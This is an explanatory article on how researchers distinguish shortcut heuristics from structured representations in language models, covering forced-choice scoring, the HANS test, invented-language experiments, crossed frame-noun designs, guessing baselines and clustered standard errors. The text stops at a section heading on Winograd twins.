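# How to tell shortcut heuristics from structured representations in language model outputs

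## How can a shortcut and a structured representation give the same answer?

A language model learns from a large body of text to estimate which word comes next, and it can arrive at the correct word in different ways. After "The capital of France is", a model may produce "Paris" because it has information about France as a country with a capital city, or only because "capital", "France" and "Paris" often appear close together in text. Researchers call a rule based only on such associations a shortcut heuristic, or shortcut. A structured representation is organised information about entities, their categories and their properties. On most everyday text the two lead to the same word, so a correct answer is weak evidence for either. To tell them apart, researchers need inputs on which the two lead to different words, and a way to score the model's response.

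### Scoring by probability

A model reads a stretch of text, the context, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). The probability of a longer phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens in place. In practice researchers add logarithms:

log P(w₁ … wₙ | context) = Σ log P(wᵢ | context, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

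In a forced choice, the tester fixes a right option (the target) and a wrong one (the foil), and counts the model as right if it gives the target the higher log-probability. Guessing uniformly at random gives a chance level of 50%, or 1/k with k options. Guessers that favor one answer require more careful baselines.

The tester can also keep the phrase fixed and change the context. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, used items in which a wug is a kind of beaver, a dax is a kind of gorilla, and the last sentence gives one of them a flat tail. They checked whether "has a flat tail" was more probable after "wug" than after "dax". Both are novel nouns, invented words about which the model has no stored facts.

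Forced choice is a lenient measure. If a model gives the target a probability of 0.03, the foil 0.01, and other words the remaining 0.96, it is scored as correct, though it would probably write neither word when generating freely. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, trained very small models on artificial sentences in which each invented noun went with one invented shape word. In forced choice, the models picked the right shape word for every noun they had met in training. But when Cacioli checked the most probable word in the whole vocabulary, it was never the right shape word in four of the five training runs, although it was some shape word about 65% of the time.

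The foil must also be built carefully, because a model can reject a bad one for a reason unrelated to the question. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) describes a test that swaps nouns between sentences like "A femur is white". If the new noun begins with a vowel, "a" has to become "an". Otherwise the foil is ungrammatical, and a model can reject it even if it has learned nothing about colour.

### Two rules that fit the same sentences

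A shortcut heuristic is a rule that uses a surface cue, such as word order or a familiar phrase, and gives right answers only when that cue happens to agree with the task. A structured representation is internal information about which entity a sentence concerns, what category the entity belongs to and which properties follow, and the model must use that information to produce its answer. In a new case, a model using the shortcut gives the answer that normally goes with the cue, while a model using the structured representation gives the answer that follows from the entity.

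In a small invented corpus, every animal noun appears in the sentence frame (the fixed words around the noun) "See the ___, it can breathe", and every tool noun appears in "Take the ___, it can rust". A model trained on these sentences could learn a frame rule, which gives "breathe" after "See" and "rust" after "Take", or a category rule, which gives "breathe" for animals and "rust" for tools.

| Item | Type | Frame rule | Category rule |
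|---|---|---|---|
| See the fox, it can … | ordinary | breathe | breathe |
| See the owl, it can … | ordinary | breathe | breathe |
| Take the hammer, it can … | ordinary | rust | rust |
| Take the chisel, it can … | ordinary | rust | rust |
| Take the fox, it can … | conflict | rust | breathe |
| See the hammer, it can … | conflict | breathe | rust |

The shortcut and the structured rule predict the same answer on ordinary items, so only conflict items, where their predictions differ, can separate them. If a fraction q of the items are conflict items, the shortcut scores 1 − q overall. On a test with 95 ordinary items and 5 conflict items, it scores 95%, which looks like near-mastery, even though it gets every conflict item wrong.

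*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) uses training examples for which a structural rule and a positional shortcut both give the right answer, then critical test items for which only the structural rule does. One of its tasks is to turn statements into yes/no questions. For simple statements, "move the main auxiliary verb to the front" and "move whichever auxiliary comes first" give the same question. They give different questions for "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", because the first auxiliary, "have", belongs to the relative clause.

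Passing the conflict items rules out the frame rule but doesn't establish the category rule. A model with no notion of an animal could give the category rule's answer on all six items in the table by memorising a list (fox: breathe, hammer: rust). To rule out such a list, the tester needs a novel noun whose category the context supplies, and preferably a second novel noun of the other category in the same context, so that the model can't rely on the mere presence of the word "animal". The wug and dax items have that form. Testers can also make conflict items with a feature swap, which exchanges the defining feature or the entity that bears it and keeps the rest as constant as possible.

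### HANS

The best-known test of this kind comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) guarantees that another (the hypothesis) is true. If it does, the label is "entailment". By 2019, the leading model, BERT, scored 84% on MNLI, a large collection of crowd-written sentence pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that crude rules could produce many of the correct answers. They identified three such rules and built a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), that includes known examples on which each rule fails.

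| Heuristic | What it treats as entailed | A pair on which it fails | MNLI training pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made of the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

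The counts in the last column show why a model might learn these rules (the overlap row includes the pairs in all the other rows). Where the overlap rule applies in MNLI, it is right 89% of the time. Even the 261 counterexamples give a model little reason to abandon the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and a model can handle those with another shortcut about the word "not".

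For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose a vocabulary in which every pairing of noun and verb was plausible, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being odd. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in the MNLI training data.

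BERT scored between 95% and 99% on the three groups where the heuristic helps, and 16%, 4% and 16% on the three where it misleads. The other three models did even worse on average on the misleading groups, with scores between 1% and 11%. BERT's six scores average about 55%, which is close to chance, but guessing would have scored near 50% on both the helpful and the misleading groups. BERT was instead following the heuristic very consistently, and the test was built so that the heuristic is wrong half the time.

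People do not show this pattern. Crowd workers found HANS hard, but they were about equally accurate when the answer was entailment (75%) and when it was not (77%). It also isn't clear that BERT lacked the grammar. McCoy and colleagues point out that the same version of BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some distinction between subject and object, yet it scored 0% on pairs that swap the two ("The doctor saw the lawyer", "The lawyer saw the doctor"). When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to its training data, it scored 100% on every part of HANS. The improvement came partly from new shortcuts, though. A version trained on misleading passive sentences, but on no passives with a valid conclusion, scored 0% on the valid ones, probably because it had learned to answer "non-entailment" to any passive premise.

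### Later models on HANS

Reruns of BERT give much the same result. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports 52% accuracy overall, and the model labeled 94.7% of the pairs "entailment". *UNMASK* (2026) reports 52.4% overall and 9.5% on the misleading overlap pairs, with wide variation around the second figure.

Larger models do better, but how much better depends heavily on how they learn the task. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had no training beyond next-word prediction. All six did poorly on HANS with no worked examples in the prompt. Even one example helped a great deal, and bigger models gained more. The researchers found almost no HANS text in the training data of two models they had built themselves, so memorised test items are unlikely to explain the results, at least for those two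 models. Small models still do worse, and *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

Results split by correct label are more useful than overall scores, which hide differences between labels. Mueller and colleagues put eight MNLI examples in the prompt and tested on 600 HANS pairs. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned two models on 1,000 MNLI examples.

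| Model | How it learned the task | Heuristic helps (%) | Heuristic misleads (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | fine-tuning, full MNLI | 97 | 12 | McCoy and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | eight examples | 92 | 81 | Mueller and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | eight examples | 72 | 91 | Mueller and colleagues |
| Flan-PaLM | eight examples | 100 | 39 | Mueller and colleagues |
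| GPT-4 | eight examples | 97 | 64 | Mueller and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fine-tuning, 1,000 examples | 100 | 39 | Gao and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | fine-tuning, 1,000 examples | 99 | 45 | Gao and colleagues |

Most rows show a weaker form of BERT's bias towards "entailment", but one GPT-3.5 version is biased towards "non-entailment". Written-out reasoning did not reliably help. When Mueller and colleagues prompted the models to describe the sentence structure before answering, GPT-4's accuracy on the misleading pairs fell from 64% to 58%, and an early GPT-3 model's fell from 82% to 2%.

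A higher overall accuracy can also be misleading. Min and colleagues measured 82% accuracy for GPT-4o with no examples in the prompt. Adding a diagram-like encoding of each sentence's meaning raised this to 87%, but it did so by exaggerating small differences between the sentences, which made the model more likely to answer "non-entailment" in general. On MNLI, the same addition lowered accuracy from 91% to 75%.

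The largest models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. The same design still reveals failures in newer systems. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a puzzle about getting to a nearby car wash, where the short distance suggests walking but the car has to be there. Across six models, the distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal of washing the car did.

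### When a surface cue is the right thing to use

Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on which rule the person who set the task intended. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on sums such as f(13, 17) = 15, where "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" both fit every example. The rules give different answers on test items such as f(17, 5), where the first gives 19 and the second gives 3. The model scored 65.3% on these items when the first rule was treated as correct and 34.7% when the second was.

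Those percentages also suggest a mixture of shortcuts and structured representations, and such mixtures seem to be common. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues asked models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and found that the answers often contradicted numerical knowledge the models had. Misra and colleagues found a different mixture in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, whose answers sometimes followed the order of the nouns but were still well above chance overall. So a model shown to use a shortcut may still have a structured representation.

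Grammar also carries information about meaning. Cacioli cites experiments in which two- and three-year-olds, on hearing a new count noun (a noun that takes "a"), apply it to other objects of the same shape and pay less attention to size or texture. The children use the form of the phrase as a clue to what kind of thing the word names, and the clue is a good one. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) also concede in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that syntax and meaning are hard to separate completely in practice. In the toy corpus, a model that knows nothing else about wugs is right to prefer "rust" after "Take the wug, it can", because everything it has seen after "Take the" was a tool, but the same preference is a mistake if the preceding sentence was "A wug is an animal".

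## Does a model choose a word from the sentence frame or from the noun?

In the toy corpus of animals and tools, a model could give every noun the right property using only "See the" or "Take the". Cacioli's April 2026 study put small language models in a similar position on a larger scale, using invented languages so that Cacioli could control which words went with which nouns and frames.

### Cacioli's invented languages

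A child who learns that balls are round and blocks are square also learns, more generally, that shape tends to define a category of objects. Psychologists call this kind of generalisation about categories an overhypothesis. It lets a child who has seen a single wug expect other wugs to have the same shape. Cacioli wanted to know whether a model can form an overhypothesis by predicting the next word in text.

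The training text covers 32 categories, each with an invented noun. In the regular version of the language, each noun always appears with the same shape word, drawn from ten invented ones, while the other features vary. A typical sentence is "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing". The words have no meaning outside the corpus, so a model can learn which ones are shape words only from their positions and the words they appear with.

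Cacioli wrote eight versions of the corpus: the regular one, three that weaken the noun's role as a category label (weak-label, paraphrased and bare), one that adds noise, one that scrambles the features, one that keeps the word frequencies but has no category structure, and the feature-swap corpus described below. Cacioli trained transformers of three sizes, from 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters, on each version with five random seeds per combination, for a total of 120 preregistered runs. The seed also determines how nouns are paired with shape words, which matters for the scoring.

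To check that the regularity was there to be found, Cacioli gave the same data to a Bayesian model from research on children's learning. It estimates a number α, which is small when members of one category nearly always share a feature. With ten equally common shapes, an observer who has seen one member of a new category expects the next to match it with probability

(1 + α/10) / (1 + α)

The estimate for the regular corpus was α = 0.005, which gives a probability of 99.6%. For the scrambled corpus it was 0.78, which gives 61%. Cacioli concludes that the data contain the overhypothesis and that any failure comes from the learning method. But the Bayesian model has an easier task, because it works from features already sorted by category, while the transformers have to discover from raw sentences that shape words exist.

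The test battery has 1,040 items of 14 types. These include 80 on nouns from the training text and others on novel nouns. On the novel nouns, the models stayed close to 50%.

### Shape nouns and texture nouns

The feature-swap corpus has two domains. In domain A, which supplies most of the text, shape defines the categories, as in the regular corpus. In domain B, texture defines them, so the members of a category share a texture word but vary in shape. A model that has learned which nouns belong to domain B should follow them with the right texture word even when the rest of the sentence contains no clue.

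When Cacioli tested the domain B nouns, the models chose the texture word on 98–100% of the items if the prompt included the sentence frame, and on 14–24% if it contained only the noun.

Cacioli offers two explanations. One is template matching, in which the models learned which kind of word each frame calls for but have no information about which domain a noun belongs to. The other is a global default to shape, which the models learned from the larger domain A and which leads them to choose shape words even after a texture noun. Cacioli takes both to mean that the models do not use the noun to identify its domain and then the right feature, but the two scores do not establish this.

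Template matching alone can't explain the noun-only scores. A model that relies entirely on the frame has nothing to go on once the frame is gone, so it should pick the target about half the time. These models picked the foil on 76–86% of the items, and they could only do that if something consistently pushed them towards it. A default to shape would do so, provided the foil is a shape word. The expected scores on domain B items depend heavily on this choice of foil:

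| Foil | Frame rule, frame present | Frame rule, noun alone | Default to shape, noun alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a shape word | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| another texture word | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A sentence frame can indicate that a texture word comes next, but not which texture word fits the noun. If the foils were other texture words, a score of 98–100% would show that the models used the noun, which is the opposite of Cacioli's conclusion. The low noun-only scores make shape foils more likely, since a default to shape wouldn't affect a choice between two texture words. Cacioli doesn't name the foils when reporting the result, but an appendix published with the study's code describes the items.

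It also leaves open whether the two domains use different frames. If they do, the frame is a cue to the domain, as "Take the" was a cue to tools. But if every sentence in both domains lists the features in the same order, a texture word is correct in the texture position whatever the noun is. A model that predicts a texture word there has learned the language's word order, and it would be odd to call that a shortcut.

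The noun-only scores limit how strong the default can be, but they say less about the noun. Suppose the default decides a fraction d of the items (always wrongly), knowledge of the noun decides a fraction n (always rightly), and the model guesses on the rest. The score s is then

s = n + (1 − n − d)/2, so d − n = 1 − 2s

A score of 14% gives d − n = 0.72, and a score of 24% gives 0.52. The models follow the default more often than the noun by that margin, but n can be anything from zero up to the score. At 24%, the models might never follow the noun and follow the default on 52% of the items, or they might follow the noun on 24% and the default on the other 76%.

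Another part of the battery supports the default. Cacioli compared items that pair count nouns with shape and items that pair mass nouns (such as "sand") with texture. The models scored about 58% on the shape items and between 0% and 13% on the texture items. Cacioli attributes this to the frames and says the models have no representation of texture. But scores that far below 50% again require a preference for the wrong answer.

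The model's tendency to produce shape words might instead come from the order of the slots. If the first descriptive word after a noun was usually a shape word in training, the model may complete a prompt that ends at the noun with a shape word because of its position. A test could separate this from a general preference for shape by using a second corpus with the order reversed. The model's default would then switch to texture if it came from position, but not if it came from the larger number of shape categories.

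### What happens when the frame is missing

Removing the frame takes away a cue, and it also produces a prompt unlike anything in the training text. That can change a model's behavior by itself. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs that were less and less like the training data. The predictions drifted towards a constant. This was roughly the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input at all:

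f* = the constant f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here the yᵢ are the correct outputs in the training data and L is the loss. For a classifier, f* is the frequency of each label in training. Kang and colleagues traced the drift to weaker activations in the network's later layers when inputs were unfamiliar. The output then depended mostly on the network's fixed bias terms, which were close to f*.

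For a next-word predictor, the equivalent of f* is the overall frequency of each word. If shape words are slightly more frequent than texture words, a model that has fallen back on these frequencies will prefer the shape word after any unfamiliar prompt. In a forced choice, probabilities of 0.06 for the shape word and 0.05 for the texture word are enough for the model to get every such item wrong.

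Only one of the eight datasets is text (Amazon reviews), and the task there was classification, so extending the result to Cacioli's models is an inference. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network. Still, *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives some reason to expect the drift in transformers. Networks whose outputs are probabilities and whose layers normalise their activations can't produce ever more extreme values on strange inputs, so they tend to settle on a default. The paper also warns that people are less likely to suspect a plausible default than a wild error. In the noun-only test, a model that falls back on word frequencies looks like one that has learned something false about texture nouns.

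### The right kind of word but the wrong word

Cacioli's models got every forced choice on trained nouns right, but in four of the five seeds they never ranked the right shape word first in free generation. This contrast seems to support template matching. Cacioli infers that the models have learned which shape goes with each noun, but that the sentence frame dominates their next-word predictions. On this account, the frame makes shape words in general more likely, and the noun has too little influence to make its own shape word the most likely.

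These two results are hard to reconcile, however. When the top word is a wrong shape word, it has a higher probability than the target. If each foil is drawn at random from the nine other shape words, it will be the top word one time in nine, and the model will then get the forced choice wrong. In those four seeds, a wrong shape word came top on about 65% of the 80 items on trained nouns, or about 52 items. The probability that none of the 52 foils ranks above the target is at most (8/9)⁵², or about 0.2% per seed, and Cacioli's result would require this to happen in all four seeds.

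So either the foils were not random shape words, or the two tests used different answer keys. The result for the fifth seed, seed 42, suggests the answer keys differed. Its top word was the right shape word on 66% of the items, almost exactly the rate at which the other four seeds produced any shape word. If all five models behaved alike and the free-generation test scored every seed against seed 42's noun–shape pairs, only seed 42 would do well. Cacioli scored the forced choices against each seed's own pairs, but does not mention doing so for free generation or for the feature swap. This explanation doesn't fully fit the results either, since a mismatched key should still give a few accidental hits among ten shape words, and Cacioli reports none.

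A mismatched key could not have caused the low noun-only scores. With the wrong key and random texture foils, the target and the foil would be equally likely to be the noun's real texture word, so the score would be near 50%. With shape foils, the key makes little difference because the comparison mostly depends on whether the model prefers texture words or shape words. The free-generation result, however, is poor evidence that the frame overrides the noun until someone rescores it seed by seed.

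### Crossing frames with nouns

A better test would combine each kind of frame with each kind of noun. In the table below, frame A and noun A go with shape in training, and frame B and noun B go with texture. The entries show which kind of word each rule predicts. The last column is for a model that has memorised which frames and nouns occur together and chooses a shape word for any other prompt.

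| Prompt | Frame rule | Noun rule | Default to shape | Memorised pairs, otherwise shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frame A, noun A | shape | shape | shape | shape |
| frame B, noun B | texture | texture | shape | texture |
| frame A, noun B | shape | texture | shape | shape |
| frame B, noun A | texture | shape | shape | shape |
| frame A only | shape | no preference | shape | shape |
| frame B only | texture | no preference | shape | shape |
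| noun A only | no preference | shape | shape | shape |
| noun B only | no preference | texture | shape | shape |

If Cacioli's framed items put each texture noun in its usual frame, the feature-swap results fill two of these eight rows, "frame B, noun B" (texture) and "noun B only" (mostly shape). None of the first three rules predicts both results. A frame rule that defaults to shape, memorisation of pairs, and a noun rule that works only in complete sentences all do. The mixed rows distinguish these explanations, because only the noun rule predicts texture for frame A with noun B, and only the frame rule predicts it for frame B with noun A.

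Scores of right and wrong still hide a weak influence behind a strong one, so it is better to compare probabilities. For each prompt, the tester can add up the probabilities of all the texture words and of all the shape words, and compute

L(frame, noun) = log P(texture words) − log P(shape words)

L is positive when the model favors texture. The four complete prompts then give three separate measurements:

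- frame effect = [L(B,A) + L(B,B) − L(A,A) − L(A,B)] / 2
- noun effect = [L(A,B) + L(B,B) − L(A,A) − L(B,A)] / 2
- default = the average of all four values

A constant preference for shape lowers all four values equally, so it cancels out of the frame and noun effects. For example, suppose a model has a default of −2, a B frame adds 4, an A frame subtracts 4, a B noun adds 1, and an A noun subtracts 1.

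| | Noun A | Noun B |
|---|---|---|
| Frame A | −7 | −5 |
| Frame B | +1 | +3 |
| No frame | −3 | −1 |

This model chooses texture for every texture noun in its usual frame (+3) and shape for every texture noun on its own (−1), so it would score 100% and 0%, a more extreme version of Cacioli's result. The accuracy scores wouldn't show that the model still uses the noun. Its noun effect is 2, so replacing a shape noun with a texture noun multiplies the odds of texture over shape by about 7.4 (e²).

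The same four values also reveal memorized pairs of frame and noun. If the frame and the noun contribute independently, L(B,B) − L(B,A) − L(A,B) + L(A,A) is zero, as it is here (3 − 1 + 5 − 7). For a model that favors texture words only for the familiar pair of frame B and noun B, with L = 3 for that pair and −3 for the other three, the result is 6. A further forced choice between two texture words can then show whether the model also favors the right one for the noun.

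The "noun only" row should use a neutral frame that occurs equally often with both domains in training, and the "frame only" row should use a neutral noun that occurs equally often in both frames. This avoids the unfamiliar prompts discussed above.

Even then, these rows have a known weakness. Researchers in natural language inference have long trained classifiers on half of the input, such as the hypothesis without its premise. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) explains that these classifiers do better than chance, although the question makes no sense without the premise. The hypotheses must therefore contain clues to the label. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that such a classifier's success shows that a cue exists, not that a model given the full input uses it. To test whether a model uses the cue, researchers have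 to change the cue and leave the rest of the input alone, as the mixed rows do.

Failure on partial input can mislead as well. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes test pairs about a crying boy that a classifier gets wrong when given only the hypothesis, but right when also given the last noun of the premise, "camera". In the training data, children near cameras tend to be smiling, so "camera" in the premise and "crying" in the hypothesis together suggest a contradiction. Testing the hypothesis alone would not reveal this crude association between two words. Similarly, a model could score 50% on frames alone and 50% on nouns alone and still be using a memorised list of frame-noun pairs.

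### Which answer is right in a mixed prompt?

The table's predictions don't settle which answer a model ought to give when a texture noun appears in a shape frame. People often follow the frame. *Word learning and the acquisition of syntactic–semantic overhypotheses* (2018) describes an experiment in which children of about three saw a new object and heard either "this is a dax" or "this is a dax one". They then had to find the other daxes or dax ones. They were less likely to take the word as a name for a shape when they heard "a dax one", where it is used like an adjective. The invented word was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the frame.

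Large language models can infer a lot from sentence frames. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of the content words in passages with nonsense and found that models could often recover the meaning. One model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". A model can therefore show a strong frame effect and still be good at interpreting language. The effect counts as a shortcut only when the noun determines the correct word and the model follows the frame anyway.

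The designer of an invented language can make the noun determine the correct word. During training, some texture nouns could appear in both frames and keep their texture words in both. The test would then use other nouns that had appeared only in frame B. Mixed prompts would also differ less from the training text. However, that text would now contain evidence against the frame rule, so the test would no longer show which rule a model learns when both fit its training text.

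*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) studied that choice in larger models. It trained versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on classification tasks in which a linguistic feature and a surface feature both predicted the label, then tested them on sentences where the two disagreed. The models could represent both kinds of feature after relatively little pretraining, but they began to prefer the linguistic ones only after more than a billion words. Their preferences also varied considerably between pairs of features, so a crossed test with one pair of frames and one pair of features could give an unrepresentative answer. Cacioli's models also learned from far less varied text than the RoBERTa models did.

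### Same frame, different word

Ordinary English allows part of the crossed test, because many words share a frame. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences that end in "to the". Some contained one of 35 verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", and others one of 36 verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk". The next word tends to be a recipient ("public", "family") after a verb of giving and a place ("airport", "scene") after a verb of motion. Both groups use the same preposition, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

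Jian and Manning averaged GPT-2's next-word probabilities for each verb over many sentences, then measured how far apart each pair of verbs was at 450 points during training. By the end, the predictions clearly depended on the verb, so a standard language model trained on natural text is not limited to a frame rule. The two groups separated about 50 training steps before verbs within a group began to differ. For two further groups of verbs, which take "with", both changes began together. In a simple model based on word counts, individual verbs began to differ before the groups separated. Jian and Manning conclude that GPT-2 learns abstract classes before the details of individual words.

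That would naturally explain how a model could come to produce some shape word before it produces the right one, but Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) show in *Exemplars in Disguise* that the order of learning is weak evidence for abstraction. They simulated learners that keep a separate record for each verb and share no information between verbs, so they cannot represent a class. One learner moves smoothly from equal probabilities for all words towards each verb's true probabilities. In 5,400 simulated runs, it appeared to learn the classes first 85% of the time and the individual verbs first 12% of the time.

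The classes pass first because Jian and Manning use a different test for each kind of learning. They count the classes as learned when verbs are reliably closer to their own group than to the other, however small the distances are. They count individual verbs as learned when the average distance within a group reaches a threshold (0.01 in the replication). Early in training all the distances are tiny, but their ranking can already be correct.

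A second simulated learner explains why the count-based model gave the opposite result. It estimates the probability of word t after a verb as

P(t) = (cₜ + k) / (N + kV)

where cₜ is how often t has followed the verb, N is the total number of observations, V is the size of the vocabulary, and k controls how cautious the learner is. With 1,000 words and 10 observations, a word seen once gets a probability of about 5% if k is 0.01, and about 0.11% if k is 10, barely more than the 0.10% for a word never seen. The incautious learner reacts strongly to each chance observation, so individual verbs drift apart before the classes emerge. The cautious one hardly reacts to single observations, and the classes appear first. Houghton and Kapatsinski obtained both orders from the same memorising learner by changing k.

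Their objection doesn't undermine Jian and Manning's finding that GPT-2's predictions depend on the verb when the preposition stays the same. But it does mean that a noun effect in the crossed test can't by itself show that a model has a texture category. A model that had memorised a separate list of likely words for every noun would also show a noun effect, and the nouns in each domain would still look like a group because their lists overlap.

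## What score would guessing give?

The tests so far mostly compare scores with 50%, the expected score for picking between two options at random. But a model that has learned nothing about a task rarely picks at random. It may always give the most common answer, favor the first option or repeat one word, and each of these patterns has its own expected score.

### Uniform, majority and prediction-marginal baselines

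Suppose a test has 100 sentence pairs. The correct label is "entailment" for 80 of them and "non-entailment" for 20, and a model answers "entailment" 90 times. The score expected from guessing depends on the guesser:

- The uniform baseline assumes a guesser that picks every label equally often. With k labels it is 1/k, which is 50% here.
- The majority baseline assumes a guesser that always gives the most common label, which scores 80%.
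- The prediction-marginal baseline assumes a guesser that gives each label as often as the model does, but without looking at the items. It scores 74%.

The last figure comes from the formula

expected accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the model's answers that are label i, and qᵢ is the share of items for which label i is correct. Here that is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Multiplying the shares is valid because a guesser that ignores the items gives answers unrelated to the correct ones. If the model scores 78%, it gets a little information from the items, but it would have done better by always answering "entailment".

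Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, asked models to name a speaker's emotion from recordings of laughs, sighs and other sounds without words. The uniform baseline was 12.5%, and the majority baseline, from always giving the most common emotion, was 32.6%. Five models scored between 15.7% and 22.7%. These scores were all below the majority baseline but above the models' prediction-marginal baselines of 9.3% to 12.6%, which are the scores expected from guessing at random with each model's own answer frequencies.

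The prediction-marginal baseline is useless when every item has the same correct label. In another part of the test, the models read emotionally neutral sentences, and "neutral" was always correct. The baseline is the share of "neutral" answers, which is also the accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6% against a baseline of 96.6%, and a model that understood every sentence would also have shown a gap of zero.

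To compare tests with different baselines, researchers often rescale the scores. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, use

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

which is 0 at chance, 1 for a perfect score and negative below chance. A score of 75% with two options and one of 62.5% with four both become 0.5 under the uniform baseline. With the prediction-marginal baseline as "chance", the formula gives a standard measure of agreement called Cohen's kappa.

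Kappa can rank models differently from accuracy. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models spot writing errors in exam questions. On one set, a judge that always answered "no error" would have agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. Gemma 3 27B also reached 93%, with a kappa of 0.02. GPT-5 reached only 87%, but its kappa was 0.30 because it found more of the errors.

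Testers can avoid much of this trouble by making every answer correct equally often. Each qᵢ is then 1/k, so Σ pᵢqᵢ is 1/k however often the model picks each answer. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows what can happen when the correct answers are unbalanced. Ovcharov gave models the four answer options from a Ukrainian exam for judges but hid the questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, which seems better than the 25% chance level. But it chose option A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the items, which gives a prediction-marginal baseline of 28.7%.

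Ovcharov then moved the correct option into each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy with the correct option in a given position equals how often it picks that position, so the four accuracies must add up to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a very strong position habit, scoring 12% with the correct option first and 65% with it last. But its four accuracies added up to 143%, an average of 36%, so it was also using the content of the options.

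### How far can luck move a score?

A guesser with an expected score of 50% will rarely score exactly 50%. For n independent items and an expected score p, the typical deviation, called the standard error, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Random guessing on 200 two-option items gives an average score of 50%, with a standard error of √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. About 95% of random guessers will score between 43% and 57%. With 80 items, the standard error is 5.6 points.

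The formula assumes that each item adds new information, but items built from one template often don't. A model that follows the sentence frame will get either nearly all the items from a template right or nearly all of them wrong. BERT scored 0% on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, and testing it on another thousand such pairs would have added almost no information.

*GYROval* (2026) gives a standard correction from survey research, the design effect:

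DEFF = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average number of items per template, and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same template. Dividing the number of items by DEFF gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. For 200 items built from ten templates:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent items | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 3.5 |
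| 0.1 | 69 | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 15.8 |

The first row applies to a guesser that flips a new coin for every item, however many templates there are. If the guesser instead flips one coin per template, the last row applies, and a score of 65% would not be unusual.

Testers seldom know ρ in advance, but they can estimate the error from the results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. One common form is

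SE = (1/n) √( Σ over templates (Σ over items in the template (sᵢ − s̄))² )

where sᵢ is the score on item i (0 or 1) and s̄ is the average score. If errors within a template are unrelated, the deviations tend to cancel before the squaring. If the whole template goes right or wrong together, they add up and the standard error grows. Another method is to resample whole groups of related items at random many times and see how much the score varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of the same question. It also cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

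These corrections need a fair number of templates. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 groups, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a significance test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. For small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favors a Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own accuracy. Writing new templates usually helps more than adding items to old ones.

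### Winograd twins and group scores

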